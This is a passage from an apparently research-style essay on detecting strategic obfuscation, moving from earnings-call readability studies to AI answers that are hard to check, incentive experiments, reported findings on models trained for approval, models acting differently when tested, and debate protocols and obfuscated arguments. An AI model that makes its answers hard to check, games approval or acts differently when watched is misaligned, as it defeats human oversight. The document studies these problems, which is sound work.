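The effects were small. For a company with $1 billion in assets, the coefficients that Huang and Bushee report imply these changes in next year's growth in operating income:

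| One standard deviation more of | Change in growth |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation in the presentation | −$1.2 million |
| Obfuscation in the answers | −$0.9 million |
| Information in both parts | +$0.8 million |

The standard deviation of that growth was about $58 million. A pattern this weak can be clear across 28,391 calls and still be almost useless for judging a single call.

The positive relation between the information component and future growth also came from a minority of the calls. It was strong in the 39 percent where the company's accounting adjustments had raised its reported income, which gave investors more reason to doubt the figures. In the other calls, the estimate was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Huang and Bushee had predicted a stronger relation where earnings were in doubt, reasoning that managers with sound results then have more to gain from explaining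 them.

Analysts seemed to respond to both components. After calls with more obfuscation, they lowered their earnings forecasts, and share prices fell immediately. After calls with more information, they raised their forecasts, but share prices rose only later. The published version, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* (Bushee and Huang, 2024), adds that the delay disappeared when investors themselves asked questions on the call.

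The forecasts also became less accurate after calls whose answers had a higher obfuscation component. Confusing answers would have this effect even if the manager didn't mean to confuse anyone. For example, a manager who doesn't understand why sales are falling may well ramble, and next year's earnings may well be poor.

### When the benchmark is unsuitable

A simple question can need a complicated answer. "What happens if you lose the lawsuit?" has a Fog score of about 3, but a good answer might need several long sentences about insurance, appeals and damages. The regression corrects only for the average relation between the complexity of questions and answers, so an honest answer to a simple question about a complicated matter will look obfuscated.

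The benchmark may also depend on the manager. Huang and Bushee assume that managers who want to inform analysts engage with them, which encourages more complex questions. If so, the information component partly measures the manager's willingness to explain, as they intend, and not just the complexity of the business. But analysts could also ask long, tangled questions because they are trying to work out what a confusing manager meant. The regression would then predict more complex answers from that manager and count part of the confusion as information.

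### Numbers and readable prose

Other features of a text can affect its Fog score without making it harder to check. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, noted that readability research usually deletes or ignores numbers. They first examined 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles on subjects such as trade and monetary policy, where company managers did not influence the wording. Sentences with numbers were about 9 percent longer than the others but used about 12 percent fewer complex words. The average Fog score was almost four points higher for the sentences without numbers. They suggest that writers naturally use plainer and more precise words around a measured quantity.

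Siano and Wysocki then examined the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results. In 77,144 of these sections, the correlation between the Fog score and the ratio of numbers to words was −0.446. This matters because earlier research had found that less profitable companies write less readable reports, which looks like an attempt to hide bad results. They reproduced that finding in 63,119 reports. When they added the prevalence of numbers to the regression, the relation between profit and Fog became much weaker, and in some versions it was no longer statistically significant. It also lost its significance in a separate set of about 20,000 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993.

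So a report may have a high Fog score only because it contains few figures. The regression for earnings calls doesn't measure how many figures the manager gives, so some of its obfuscation component could also come from a lack of figures. Siano and Wysocki studied written reports, so their results can't be used to estimate how much.

Siano and Wysocki's finding doesn't rule out strategic behaviour by managers, though. More profitable companies included more numbers, even after controlling for Fog. A manager with poor results might leave figures out because they would make the results easy to check. In that case, controlling for numbers removes some of the strategic behaviour the researcher is trying to detect. Siano and Wysocki say they can't establish whether numbers cause plainer prose or both follow from what the manager wants to disclose.

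### Clearer good news

Even a real difference in readability between good and bad news doesn't show which of the two the writer altered. In an experiment, Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018), *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, asked experienced managers to write about good or bad performance. The bad news was less readable than the good news, but only when managers had a stronger motive to present themselves well. Asay and colleagues concluded that this was mainly because managers tried to make good news more readable, not because they tried to obscure poor performance. Managers presented bad news favourably in other ways, such as explaining its causes and talking more about the future.

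A remainder can't show whether managers simplify good news or complicate bad news, because it measures each text against the average. Suppose half the reports in a set contain good news and have a Fog score of 16, while the other half contain bad news and have a score of 18. If nothing else differs, the predicted score is 17 for every report, and the remainders are −1 for good news and +1 for bad. The remainders would be the same whether managers normally write at 18 and simplify their good news or normally write at 16 and complicate their bad news.

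Readers would benefit from clearer bad news in both cases. But in the first case, nobody added complexity to the bad news. It may be complex only because the manager saw no reason to simplify it. This is incidental complexity as defined earlier, even though the manager had a motive for the difference.

### Applying the method to AI answers

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 AI answers. For each one, it knows how long a reviewer spent checking and whether the answer later turned out to be correct. Checking time can take the place of the Fog score here. An invented formula for predicting it might be

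minutes = 1 + 6 × difficulty + 0.5 × required items + field allowance

Difficulty is the share of independent solvers who got the question wrong. The required items are the premises, steps and sources that any adequate answer needs. The field allowance is 0 for mathematics and 2 for law. If half of the solvers got a legal question wrong and it requires eight items, the predicted time is 1 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 10 minutes. If the reviewer took 13 minutes, the remainder is 3 minutes.

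The predictors should describe the question rather than the answer. Suppose the model pads its legal answer with 20 unnecessary items that each take half a minute to check. Checking then takes 20 minutes instead of the predicted 10, which leaves a remainder of 10. But if the company bases its prediction on the items in the answer instead of the required ones, the prediction also rises to 20 minutes and the remainder falls to zero. Using other models' answers as a benchmark has a similar weakness, because models with similar training may all add the same padding.

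The company can then compare correct and incorrect answers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all the questions come from one field and require the same number of items, and that they are either easy or hard:

| Questions | Correct answers | Average time | Incorrect answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 6 minutes | 200 | 7 minutes |
| Hard | 400 | 14 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

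Over all questions, incorrect answers took an average of 13 minutes and correct ones 8.7. Most of that gap of 4.3 minutes exists because the model makes more mistakes on hard questions. Among questions of the same rated difficulty, the gap is one minute. (If the company first predicted the time from difficulty alone and then compared the average remainders, it would get a gap of only 0.8 minutes, because the prediction would attribute some of the extra time for incorrect answers to difficulty. Putting difficulty and correctness into the same regression avoids this.)

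The remaining minute could still come from difficulty. Suppose that some of the hard questions take 12 minutes to check and the rest take 16, whether the answer is right or wrong:

| Hard questions | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes to check | 200 | 150 |
| 16 minutes to check | 200 | 450 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 15 minutes |

Correctness has no effect on checking time within either row, but the overall averages for correct and incorrect answers still differ by a minute because the model fails more often on the questions that take longer to check. A rating that puts all these questions in one category can't reveal this, but comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would, if the records contain enough of both.

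Even a gap in complexity between answers to the same question could come from poor writing. A model that loses track of a problem may produce a wrong answer and a muddled explanation without gaining anything from the muddle. Adding a measure of writing quality to the regression wouldn't solve this, because deliberately obscure writing would also score badly.

Equal average review times can also hide a difference between correct and incorrect answers. Reviewers who choose when to stop can reject an incorrect answer at the first error they find, but they have to read all of a correct one. If both kinds average ten minutes, the average for incorrect answers might combine quick rejections of obvious errors with long, unsuccessful searches for subtle ones. The company should therefore compare how often reviewers accepted incorrect answers, as well as how long they took.

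If a gap remains after these comparisons, it would show that reviewers take longer to check incorrect answers than correct answers to the same questions. The company could use this gap to decide how much time to allow for checking. It still wouldn't know whether the model could have written answers that were easier to check, or whether training had rewarded the model for writing answers that were hard to check.

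For the first of these, the company could write reference explanations for 50 of the answers with the largest remainders and for 50 chosen at random, then time new reviewers on both versions. New timings are needed because some of the largest remainders will come from reviewers who left the answer open during a break.

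## Testing for strategy by changing the incentives

Records can show which answers took surprisingly long to check, and timing evaluators on reference explanations can show that some of the complexity was removable. To find out why the complexity was there, an experimenter can change what the producer gains from slow checking and keep everything else the same. The producer explains the same answers under two incentives, and evaluators check both sets of explanations. If checking takes longer only when the producer benefits from slow checking, poor writing is an unlikely cause, because a poor writer would write badly under either incentive.

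A new incentive could also change which answers the producer gives, so the answers have to stay fixed. The experimenter can do this by supplying each answer and asking only for an explanation. Every explanation must also include the premises, steps and evidence on the experimenter's list of necessary content. Both explanations of an answer then have the same reference, so an incentive that adds 5 minutes to the verification cost also adds 5 minutes to the excess.

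### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model explains 200 answers and has reason to think half of them are weak. The experimenter sorts them beforehand by asking the model each question 20 times. An answer it gives 19 times counts as strong, and one it gives only eight times counts as weak. Models can be consistently wrong, so the experimenter can choose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each group.

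In one condition, an answer key decides whether the model earns a point, so the explanation can't affect the reward. In the other, the model earns a point whenever an evaluator accepts the answer. These are the invented verification costs at 75 percent accuracy:

| | Reward for correctness | Reward for approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answers | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Strong answers | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 minute |

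The difference in differences is 5 − 1 = 4 minutes. It excludes anything the approval reward adds to every explanation, such as a longer introduction. It also excludes the difficulty of the questions, because each row compares the same answers under two rewards. The 4 minutes fit the pattern in the number game, where senders used long reports mostly to hide low numbers. But if each of the four times has a standard error of 1 minute and the errors are independent, the difference in differences has a standard error of 2 minutes, so the result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

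A difference in differences of zero wouldn't rule out strategy, because a producer may complicate strong and weak answers alike, as in Perez-Richet and Prady's model. If approval also raised the time for strong answers from 6 minutes to 11, the result would be zero. A study should therefore also report the increase for each group.

An honest producer that responds to doubt by adding evidence and caveats could also cause the 4 minutes. This explanation is less plausible if the added material doesn't make evaluators more accurate, even at the longest time budget.

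### Making slow checking pay

Rewarding approval encourages every kind of persuasion, and some kinds may slow checking only as a side effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) assigned persuasion prompts at random and found that a prompt to supply information increased both persuasion and the number of claims more in GPT-4.5 than in an older version of GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So a producer might add claims because readers find them convincing rather than because they take time to check.

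Changing the evaluator's time budget is a better way to isolate what a producer gains from slow checking, because the producer wants approval in both conditions. In the example, an evaluator needs 7 minutes to check a weak answer with the simpler explanation and 12 with the more complicated one. He can check either version in 20 minutes and neither in 2, but in 9 minutes he can check only the simpler one. If he accepts whatever he can't fault in the time he has, complexity helps a strategic producer most when he has 9 minutes. On learning that the evaluator has 9 minutes instead of 20, a strategic producer should therefore make the explanation more complicated, while an honest producer has a reason to simplify it.

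The experimenter can also vary the evaluator's skill. An honest producer would spell out more steps for a weak evaluator, which makes the text longer but easier to check. A producer that gains from missed errors has more reason to complicate the text for a weak evaluator than for one who would find the errors regardless. The experimenter should time the same group of people checking both the explanations written for weak evaluators and those written for skilled ones. Otherwise, a difference in the evaluators' skill could be mistaken for a difference in complexity.

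Grading a producer against an answer key removes any gain from confusing an evaluator, but also any gain from being clear. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline model was rewarded only for right answers, and its solutions still became hard to read. A useful third condition rewards the producer whenever the evaluator accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

Before the experiment, it's worth confirming that complexity benefits the producer. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) calculates the benefit for a seller choosing between price formats by multiplying the profit on a sale by the change in the chance of a sale, averaging the result over the possible situations, and subtracting the cost of the added complexity. The same approach works for answers and explanations. Suppose evaluators accept 50 percent of incorrect answers with simple explanations and 70 percent with complicated ones. A producer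 that earns a point per acceptance then gains an average of 0.2 points per incorrect answer, minus anything it loses by writing the complicated version. If the evaluators reject whatever they can't finish checking, complexity may lose points, in which case even a strategic producer would avoid it.

In an experiment in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a language model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who tried to guess it. The model's payoff was highest when the guess was too high by a set amount. In theory, the sender should then reveal only the interval that contains the number. Instead, the models usually stated the number plus the set amount. When that amount was 0.01, 99.5 percent of their messages were within 0.002 of the sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

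The receiver was a statistical program that had learned to subtract the exaggeration, so vague messages would have left the models worse off than clear ones. This result therefore may not mean that the models are indifferent to incentives. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

### Random assignment, repeated samples and blind evaluators

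A model can explain each answer under both incentives, starting fresh each time. A person who has already explained an answer can't start fresh, so the experimenter has to assign human producers to incentives at random. The experimenter also has to assign evaluators at random, whether the producers are models or people. If faster evaluators happened to check most of the explanations written for approval, the effect of the incentive would look smaller than it is.

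A model's output varies between runs, so two explanations written under different incentives may differ only by chance. Collecting ten under each incentive reduces this problem, but all twenty still concern one question, and the results may not hold for others. Adding questions therefore helps more than adding samples of the same question.

If the incentive is a training reward, the experimenter also needs several training runs, because the result can differ from one run to the next. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Gemma model on its own approval five times, each with a different random seed. In three runs, the rate at which the model accepted its own wrong answers rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent. In the other two, it didn't rise.

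Evaluators shouldn't know which incentive an explanation was written under. If they knew a text was written for approval, they might read it more suspiciously and take longer, which would itself produce the expected result. The experimenter should also delete phrases that reveal the incentive, such as mentions of the reward.

The test should measure how long evaluators need to judge accurately, along with both error rates, rather than how much they liked the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made users accept more AI answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Showing arguments for and against the answer together was the only format that helped users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of whether explanations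 help users make this distinction, called "error verifiability".

### Experiments that change the reward

Zhou's main experiment swapped the training reward and kept the questions and training method the same. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then moved it towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94 percent of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at only about 20 percent. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent.

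As a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. Rewarding the judge's approval instead raised the judge's acceptance rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the false acceptances.

It does not show that verification cost rose, though. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. On 128 problems, the same model accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before judging, compared with 72 percent when the prompt just told it to recompute. The errors were easy to find for a judge that worked out the problem first. Gemma's outputs did get longer in the three runs where false acceptance rose, but nobody timed evaluators on them.

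Zhou also had to keep accuracy low for the effect to be large. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The main experiment limited the model's reasoning so that it was wrong about 80 percent of the time. When the model could reason at length and was right 84 percent of the time, the gap after training was only 8.6 points. An incentive test therefore needs questions that the producer often gets wrong.

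*Machine Bullshit* comes closer to the two-by-two design, because it compares a model before and after training for user satisfaction and also varies what the model knows. A shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b saw whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. The table shows how often it claimed that the product did:

| What the assistant saw | Before training | After training | Increase |
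|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 10.3 points |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 63.6 points |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 56.1 points |

The difference in differences between the last row and the first is 45.8 points, partly because the first row could rise by only 12.5 points before reaching 100 percent. The study also had no control trained for correctness, and it measured false claims rather than complexity.

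In another experiment in the same paper, models produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading truths and unsupported claims when prompts asked them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. But people's agreement on which texts contained these was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Timings would therefore be a sounder measure than such labels.

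Rewarding persuasion doesn't always make an evaluator less accurate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. They selected the debaters' prompts over 20 generations, either for winning debates or for helping the judge reach the correct answer. On new questions, judges were often at least as accurate with the prompts selected for winning. However, each debater had an opponent that could point out errors, and a limit of 150 words per argument prevented padding. Some comparisons used only three questions.

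*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) varied the judge's strength during training. When each debater spoke only once, a weakened judge became unreliable much more readily than the standard one. Adding a rebuttal raised the trained model's accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the standard judge.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measured people's accuracy on a quiz while another person or a model tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Truthful persuasion raised their accuracy and deceptive persuasion lowered it. But the answer being argued for changed along with the persuader's goal, so the study doesn't show how the goal alone affects an explanation.

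Neither these experiments nor the one by Wen and colleagues measured how long evaluators needed to check explanations of the same answers under two incentives. There is therefore little direct evidence that incentives change excess verification cost, although Zhou's control shows that a reward for approval can raise false acceptance.

### Response to incentives, habit or inability

A request for the simplest version that an evaluator could still check adds a second piece of evidence. Together with the incentive test, it has four possible results:

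| Does approval raise the excess? | Does the producer simplify on request? | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It responds to incentives and can write more simply |
| Yes | No | It responds to incentives but didn't follow the request |
| No | Yes | It has a habit of complexity, perhaps from training |
| No | No | It may be unable to write more simply |

The third result needs a further experiment because a model that learned in training to write complicated explanations may keep writing them whatever reward the prompt describes. To find out where the habit came from, the experimenter can compare versions of the model from before and after training, or train two copies with different rewards. If only the copy trained for approval develops the habit, and only when its evaluator has too little time to check the explanations, training probably rewarded explanations that were hard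 to check.

If a producer gives a simpler version on request, that shows it was able to, but not that it had a motive to withhold that version earlier. A student who hands in a rambling proof can often shorten it when the teacher asks, and may not have thought of doing so before. The new version also has to pass the content check and take less time to check. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages when the prompt included the number of intervals the theory called for. Without that hint, they didn't use the vague strategy, so ability alone is weak evidence of what a model will do.

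If the producer fails to simplify its output, that is only moderate evidence that it can't. It may have misunderstood the request, so the experimenter should try several wordings. Another model may also succeed where the producer fails, as when the translator in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* rewrites another model's solutions. Such a success would show that the complexity was removable, but not that the producer could have removed it.

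Ability can also change a producer's incentives. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) rewarded models for claiming that a statement could be derived, even if they gave no certificate and the claim was false. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. Someone who compared two models without measuring this skill could mistake the more capable one for the more honest one.

Even a clear response to incentives doesn't show that a model planned to confuse anyone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of invented references, describes only the models' behaviour and makes no claim about their goals.

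### Stated reasons and recognised tests

Asking a model why its explanation is so long yields only weak evidence. Its reply comes from the same training as the explanation, and a model trained for approval may give whatever reason sounds best. An admission that the length was strategic isn't much better, since the wording of the question may have prompted it.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that models' accounts of their own answers can help predict behaviour but are not always faithful. It tests these accounts by changing one factor at a time. In a hiring example, a model reports how much a candidate's lateness or experience affected its choice, and a verifier changes that detail to see whether the choice changes. The incentive test changes the reward instead. If a model says it wrote at length to be thorough, but its explanations become quick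 to check once approval is no longer rewarded, the checking times are better evidence of why it wrote at length than its own statement.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be misleading. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 41 percent more hidden reasoning when a prompt sounded like an evaluation than when it sounded like ordinary use. This happened at both reasoning settings tested, with 50 responses to each kind of prompt. If only the approval prompt sounds like an evaluation, that alone could create a difference in complexity.

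Wording both prompts alike avoids this false alarm, but the test can still miss strategic behaviour. A model that detects that both conditions are tests may write plainly in both but differently for real users. Using questions from ordinary use makes the model less likely to detect the test, but can't rule it out.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changes what models believe about a grader's preferences, such as which of two Python code styles the grader prefers. Two models that had learned to exploit rewards differed more in their behavior under the contrasting beliefs than their unmodified originals did. A similar experiment could vary what models believe about how carefully graders check.

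### How often an accusation would be wrong

If strategic producers are rare, even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 producers, of which 50 add complexity strategically. The test flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. That gives 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of the flagged producers are strategic. If only 10 producers were strategic, the figure would be about 7 percent.

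Testing the 135 flagged producers again with new questions would help if the errors in the two tests are independent. About 32 of the 40 strategic producers and 9 or 10 of the 95 others would fail again, so about 77 percent of those who failed twice would be strategic. But some false alarms have lasting causes, and repeating the same test wouldn't remove them. For example, a producer that honestly adds caveats whenever it is unsure may fail every time.

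Trying many comparisons makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tries ten independent comparisons on an innocent producer, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65 percent. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing the results.

Judging strategy from the text alone is risky. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge whether a response shows "strategic vagueness", using signs such as hedging and phrases like "experts say". A writer who is honestly unsure will hedge too, so the model can detect vagueness but can't tell whether it is strategic without seeing how the response changes when the incentive does.

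The 80 and 10 percent in the example are also hard to estimate for a real test, because the auditor needs producers already known to be strategic or innocent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that labelling a model's behaviour as strategic deception requires claims about its beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles them. An auditor could train some models to gain from slow checking and others not to, then see how often the test flags each kind. But the error rates might not apply to models trained in the ordinary way, a problem that Wen and colleagues' detector also had.

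## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

In most of the tests so far, the producer had no opponent. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, which adds a second AI system that benefits from exposing the producer's errors. The two systems argue in front of an evaluator, usually called the judge, and developers can train both on the judge's verdicts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a long change to a computer program. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author of the change traces the function through that input, and the opponent disputes a single step, a call to a code library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented.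 The judge then only has to check which version the program uses.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debaters go down four levels, the argument has 10,000 basic claims and the judge checks one. If only one of them is false, a judge who picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. An opponent can lead the judge to it, but only if the opponent can tell at each level which of the ten claims is false.

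### The factoring debate

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described arguments whose flaw no opponent can locate, and called them obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example concerns prime numbers. In a small version, a debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime and divides the claim into nine parts: no number from 2 to 9 divides 8,051, no number from 10 to 19 does, and so on up to 80 to 89. Eight parts are true. An opponent that can do long division finds that 83 divides 8,051 and points the judge to the ninth.

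Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. Both therefore know that one of the ranges contains a divisor, but neither can feasibly find out which. If an opponent could always choose the half of the remaining numbers that contains a divisor, it would find a factor after about 1,000 choices, and nobody knows a fast way to factor products like this one. If either debater could find the factors, they would be a certificate that anyone could check.

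An opponent that guesses will almost certainly choose a range without a divisor. With ten ranges at each level, the debate takes about 300 levels to reach a single number. The judge then correctly confirms that this number is not a divisor, and the debater with the false claim wins.

A similar trick works outside arithmetic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater can pick a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then claim both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong because F is false. Exactly one claim is therefore wrong, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true doesn't know which. A slightly longer version splits each claim again without adding another error, so ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims with only one error among them.

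Barnes and Christiano first encountered the problem when people debated physics questions. Debaters defending wrong answers could often build long arguments whose mistake their opponents could not find without checking every step. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so it is unclear how much the problem depended on the particular debaters.

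### Why an honest argument can look the same

The opponent in the factoring debate can also argue for the right answer. It can report the result of the Miller–Rabin test and prove that the test never calls a prime number composite. But that proof has many steps too, and the other debater can reply that one of them must be wrong, without saying which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains a mistake somewhere.

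Checking a few steps hardly helps, for the same reason that checking five of 80 claims did little in Bańka and Chudziak's model. If an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps and only one contains an error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the error 98 percent of the time.

In the factoring debate, a judge could ask how anyone would know that a range of such large numbers contains no divisor. The physics arguments had no weakness that obvious. An honest expert may also know an answer from long experience but have to build a step-by-step argument for a judge who lacks it. That argument looks as long and roundabout as a dishonest one, and a single wrong step may make it fail just as completely.

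This limits what a detector can learn from the text alone. Each step in the argument, such as "No number from 80 to 89 divides 8,051", is short and clear, so a legibility rating would probably be high. Comparing the argument with a reference explanation wouldn't expose the error either, because the reference would contain the same error and be about as hard to check. A detector might learn to flag long arguments that divide a question into many similar cases, but it would also flag honest proofs that do this. To reliably separate the flawed arguments from the honest proofs, it would often have to find the error, which neither debater can do.

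Evidence about what the debater can do may be more useful. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of the other debater which range contains a factor. The opponent knows the answer, so a wrong reply would show that the debater makes claims about ranges without being able to check them. The test requires making new problems that resemble the original and have known answers, which isn't possible in every subject. The fresh copy could also admit that it doesn't know.

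### When the opponent can redo the work

The opponent has an easier task if it can repeat the work behind the answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) treat an answer as the result of a computation with *T* steps, each of which a person could judge. They call their method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation. The theory behind the 2018 proposal assumed that the honest debater also had unlimited computation, which no real system has.

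Suppose an AI system has processed 1,024 transactions on a bank account and reports a final balance of $5,300, when the correct balance is $5,200. The debate goes as follows:

1. The system states what the balance was after transaction 512.
2. The opponent, which has processed the transactions too, compares this with its own figure. If the stated balance is right, there must be a mistake in the second half. If it is wrong, there must be one in the first half. The opponent chooses the half with the mistake.
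3. The system states the balance in the middle of that half, and the two continue in this way until one transaction is left.

After ten rounds, the judge might see a balance of $4,100, a deposit of $50 and a new balance of $4,250. The judge has read ten middle balances and checked one addition. For a million transactions, the judge would read about 20 middle balances. In general, the judge reads about log₂ *T* states and checks a single step between two of them. An honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than doing the computation once.

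The judge also has to read more when each state is larger. A balance is one number, but the state of a half-written contract might be the whole draft. In another version of the method, the system writes out every step, the opponent points to a wrong one, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on.

People often disagree about a step in an argument, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. For these cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debater predict what share of people would say yes. If the opponent challenges a prediction, the judge tests it by asking people. This works only if small errors in the predicted shares have little effect on the final result, as when the result is an average of many answers. It fails when the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because one changed answer reverses it.

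The number of people the judge has to ask doesn't depend on *T*, but it can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, one challenge takes about 20 million human judgements, even if errors in the shares don't grow in the result. Those constants are there to make a proof work, and in practice far fewer judgements would presumably be enough.

This guarantee covers only computations whose steps the debaters can write out in full and a person could check by reading, so it excludes obfuscated arguments. In the factoring debate, trying every number in one of the ranges would take far too long. Similarly, a model may learn in training to recognise the right answer quickly, even though reasoning that a person could judge step by step would be too long for any debater to produce. The debaters then have to divide the answer into claims that they can't recompute, and the opponent may again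 be unable to tell which of them is false. The 2024 paper leaves open whether another kind of debate could handle such answers.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first released in June 2025, is a partial solution. The prover answers the question, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each of the prover's claims is true. The estimator doesn't have to say which claim is false. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't do this and receives almost no reward.

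The debate has these steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns more when that probability favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
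4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and both sides repeat the process for it.
5. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The rewards increase with each level, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early and correct ones later loses more when the prover exposes the change than it gained before.

To see how this deals with an obfuscated argument, suppose a false claim has ten parts, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one part is false and gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge then checks that part. Nine times out of ten the part is true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false, and the prover loses 0.9. The average is

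0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90 percent is too high also gives an average of zero. If the prover divides each part into ten smaller ones, the estimator can give each of the 100 smaller parts a 99 percent chance of being true, and the average is still zero. Under the original rules, the opponent had to pick the false part, and a guess would have been right one time in ten with ten parts and one time in 100 with 100.

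### What the estimator needs to know

The prover gains if it knows more than the estimator. In the example, a prover that could recognise one of the true parts would say that 90 percent was too low for that part and gain 0.1 points every time. So the estimator's probabilities need to account for anything the prover can work out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the estimator's probabilities need only be computationally indistinguishable from the truth. If someone drew answers at random using those probabilities, no small calculation, even one that could consult the prover, would tell them apart from the true answers on average over many questions. If the prover has no idea which of the ten parts is false, giving every part the same probability passes this test, even though nine parts are true and one is false.

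The proof that a suitable estimator exists begins with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If some calculation can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the next step shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference. A standard result in optimisation limits the number of shifts, and therefore the size of the estimator. Each shift uses the true answers, so nobody could use this procedure on questions whose answers they don't know. In practice, training would have to find a good estimator without the true answers.

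### Stability

An estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one. If the estimator claims that exactly one part is false, and that each part is equally likely to be the false one, it is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points wrong about each part. With 400 parts, it would be a quarter of a point wrong about each. The honest prover can expose these errors, but it earns very little for doing so because each error is so small.

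To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The argument that needs all ten parts has a ρ of 10, and one that needs all 400 has 400.

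Their example of a more stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 400 out of 600 studies did, at least 100 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An estimator that denied the majority would have to give the 400 studies an average chance of at least 25 percent of being wrong, which is a large error if all of them are sound. This argument has a ρ of about 4. A programmer could make the argument for a program more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the argument still holds if one test turns out to be weak.

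### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The main theorem gives two guarantees about the prover's average reward in a debate with *d* levels of subclaims:

- If an honest prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computation the estimator uses.
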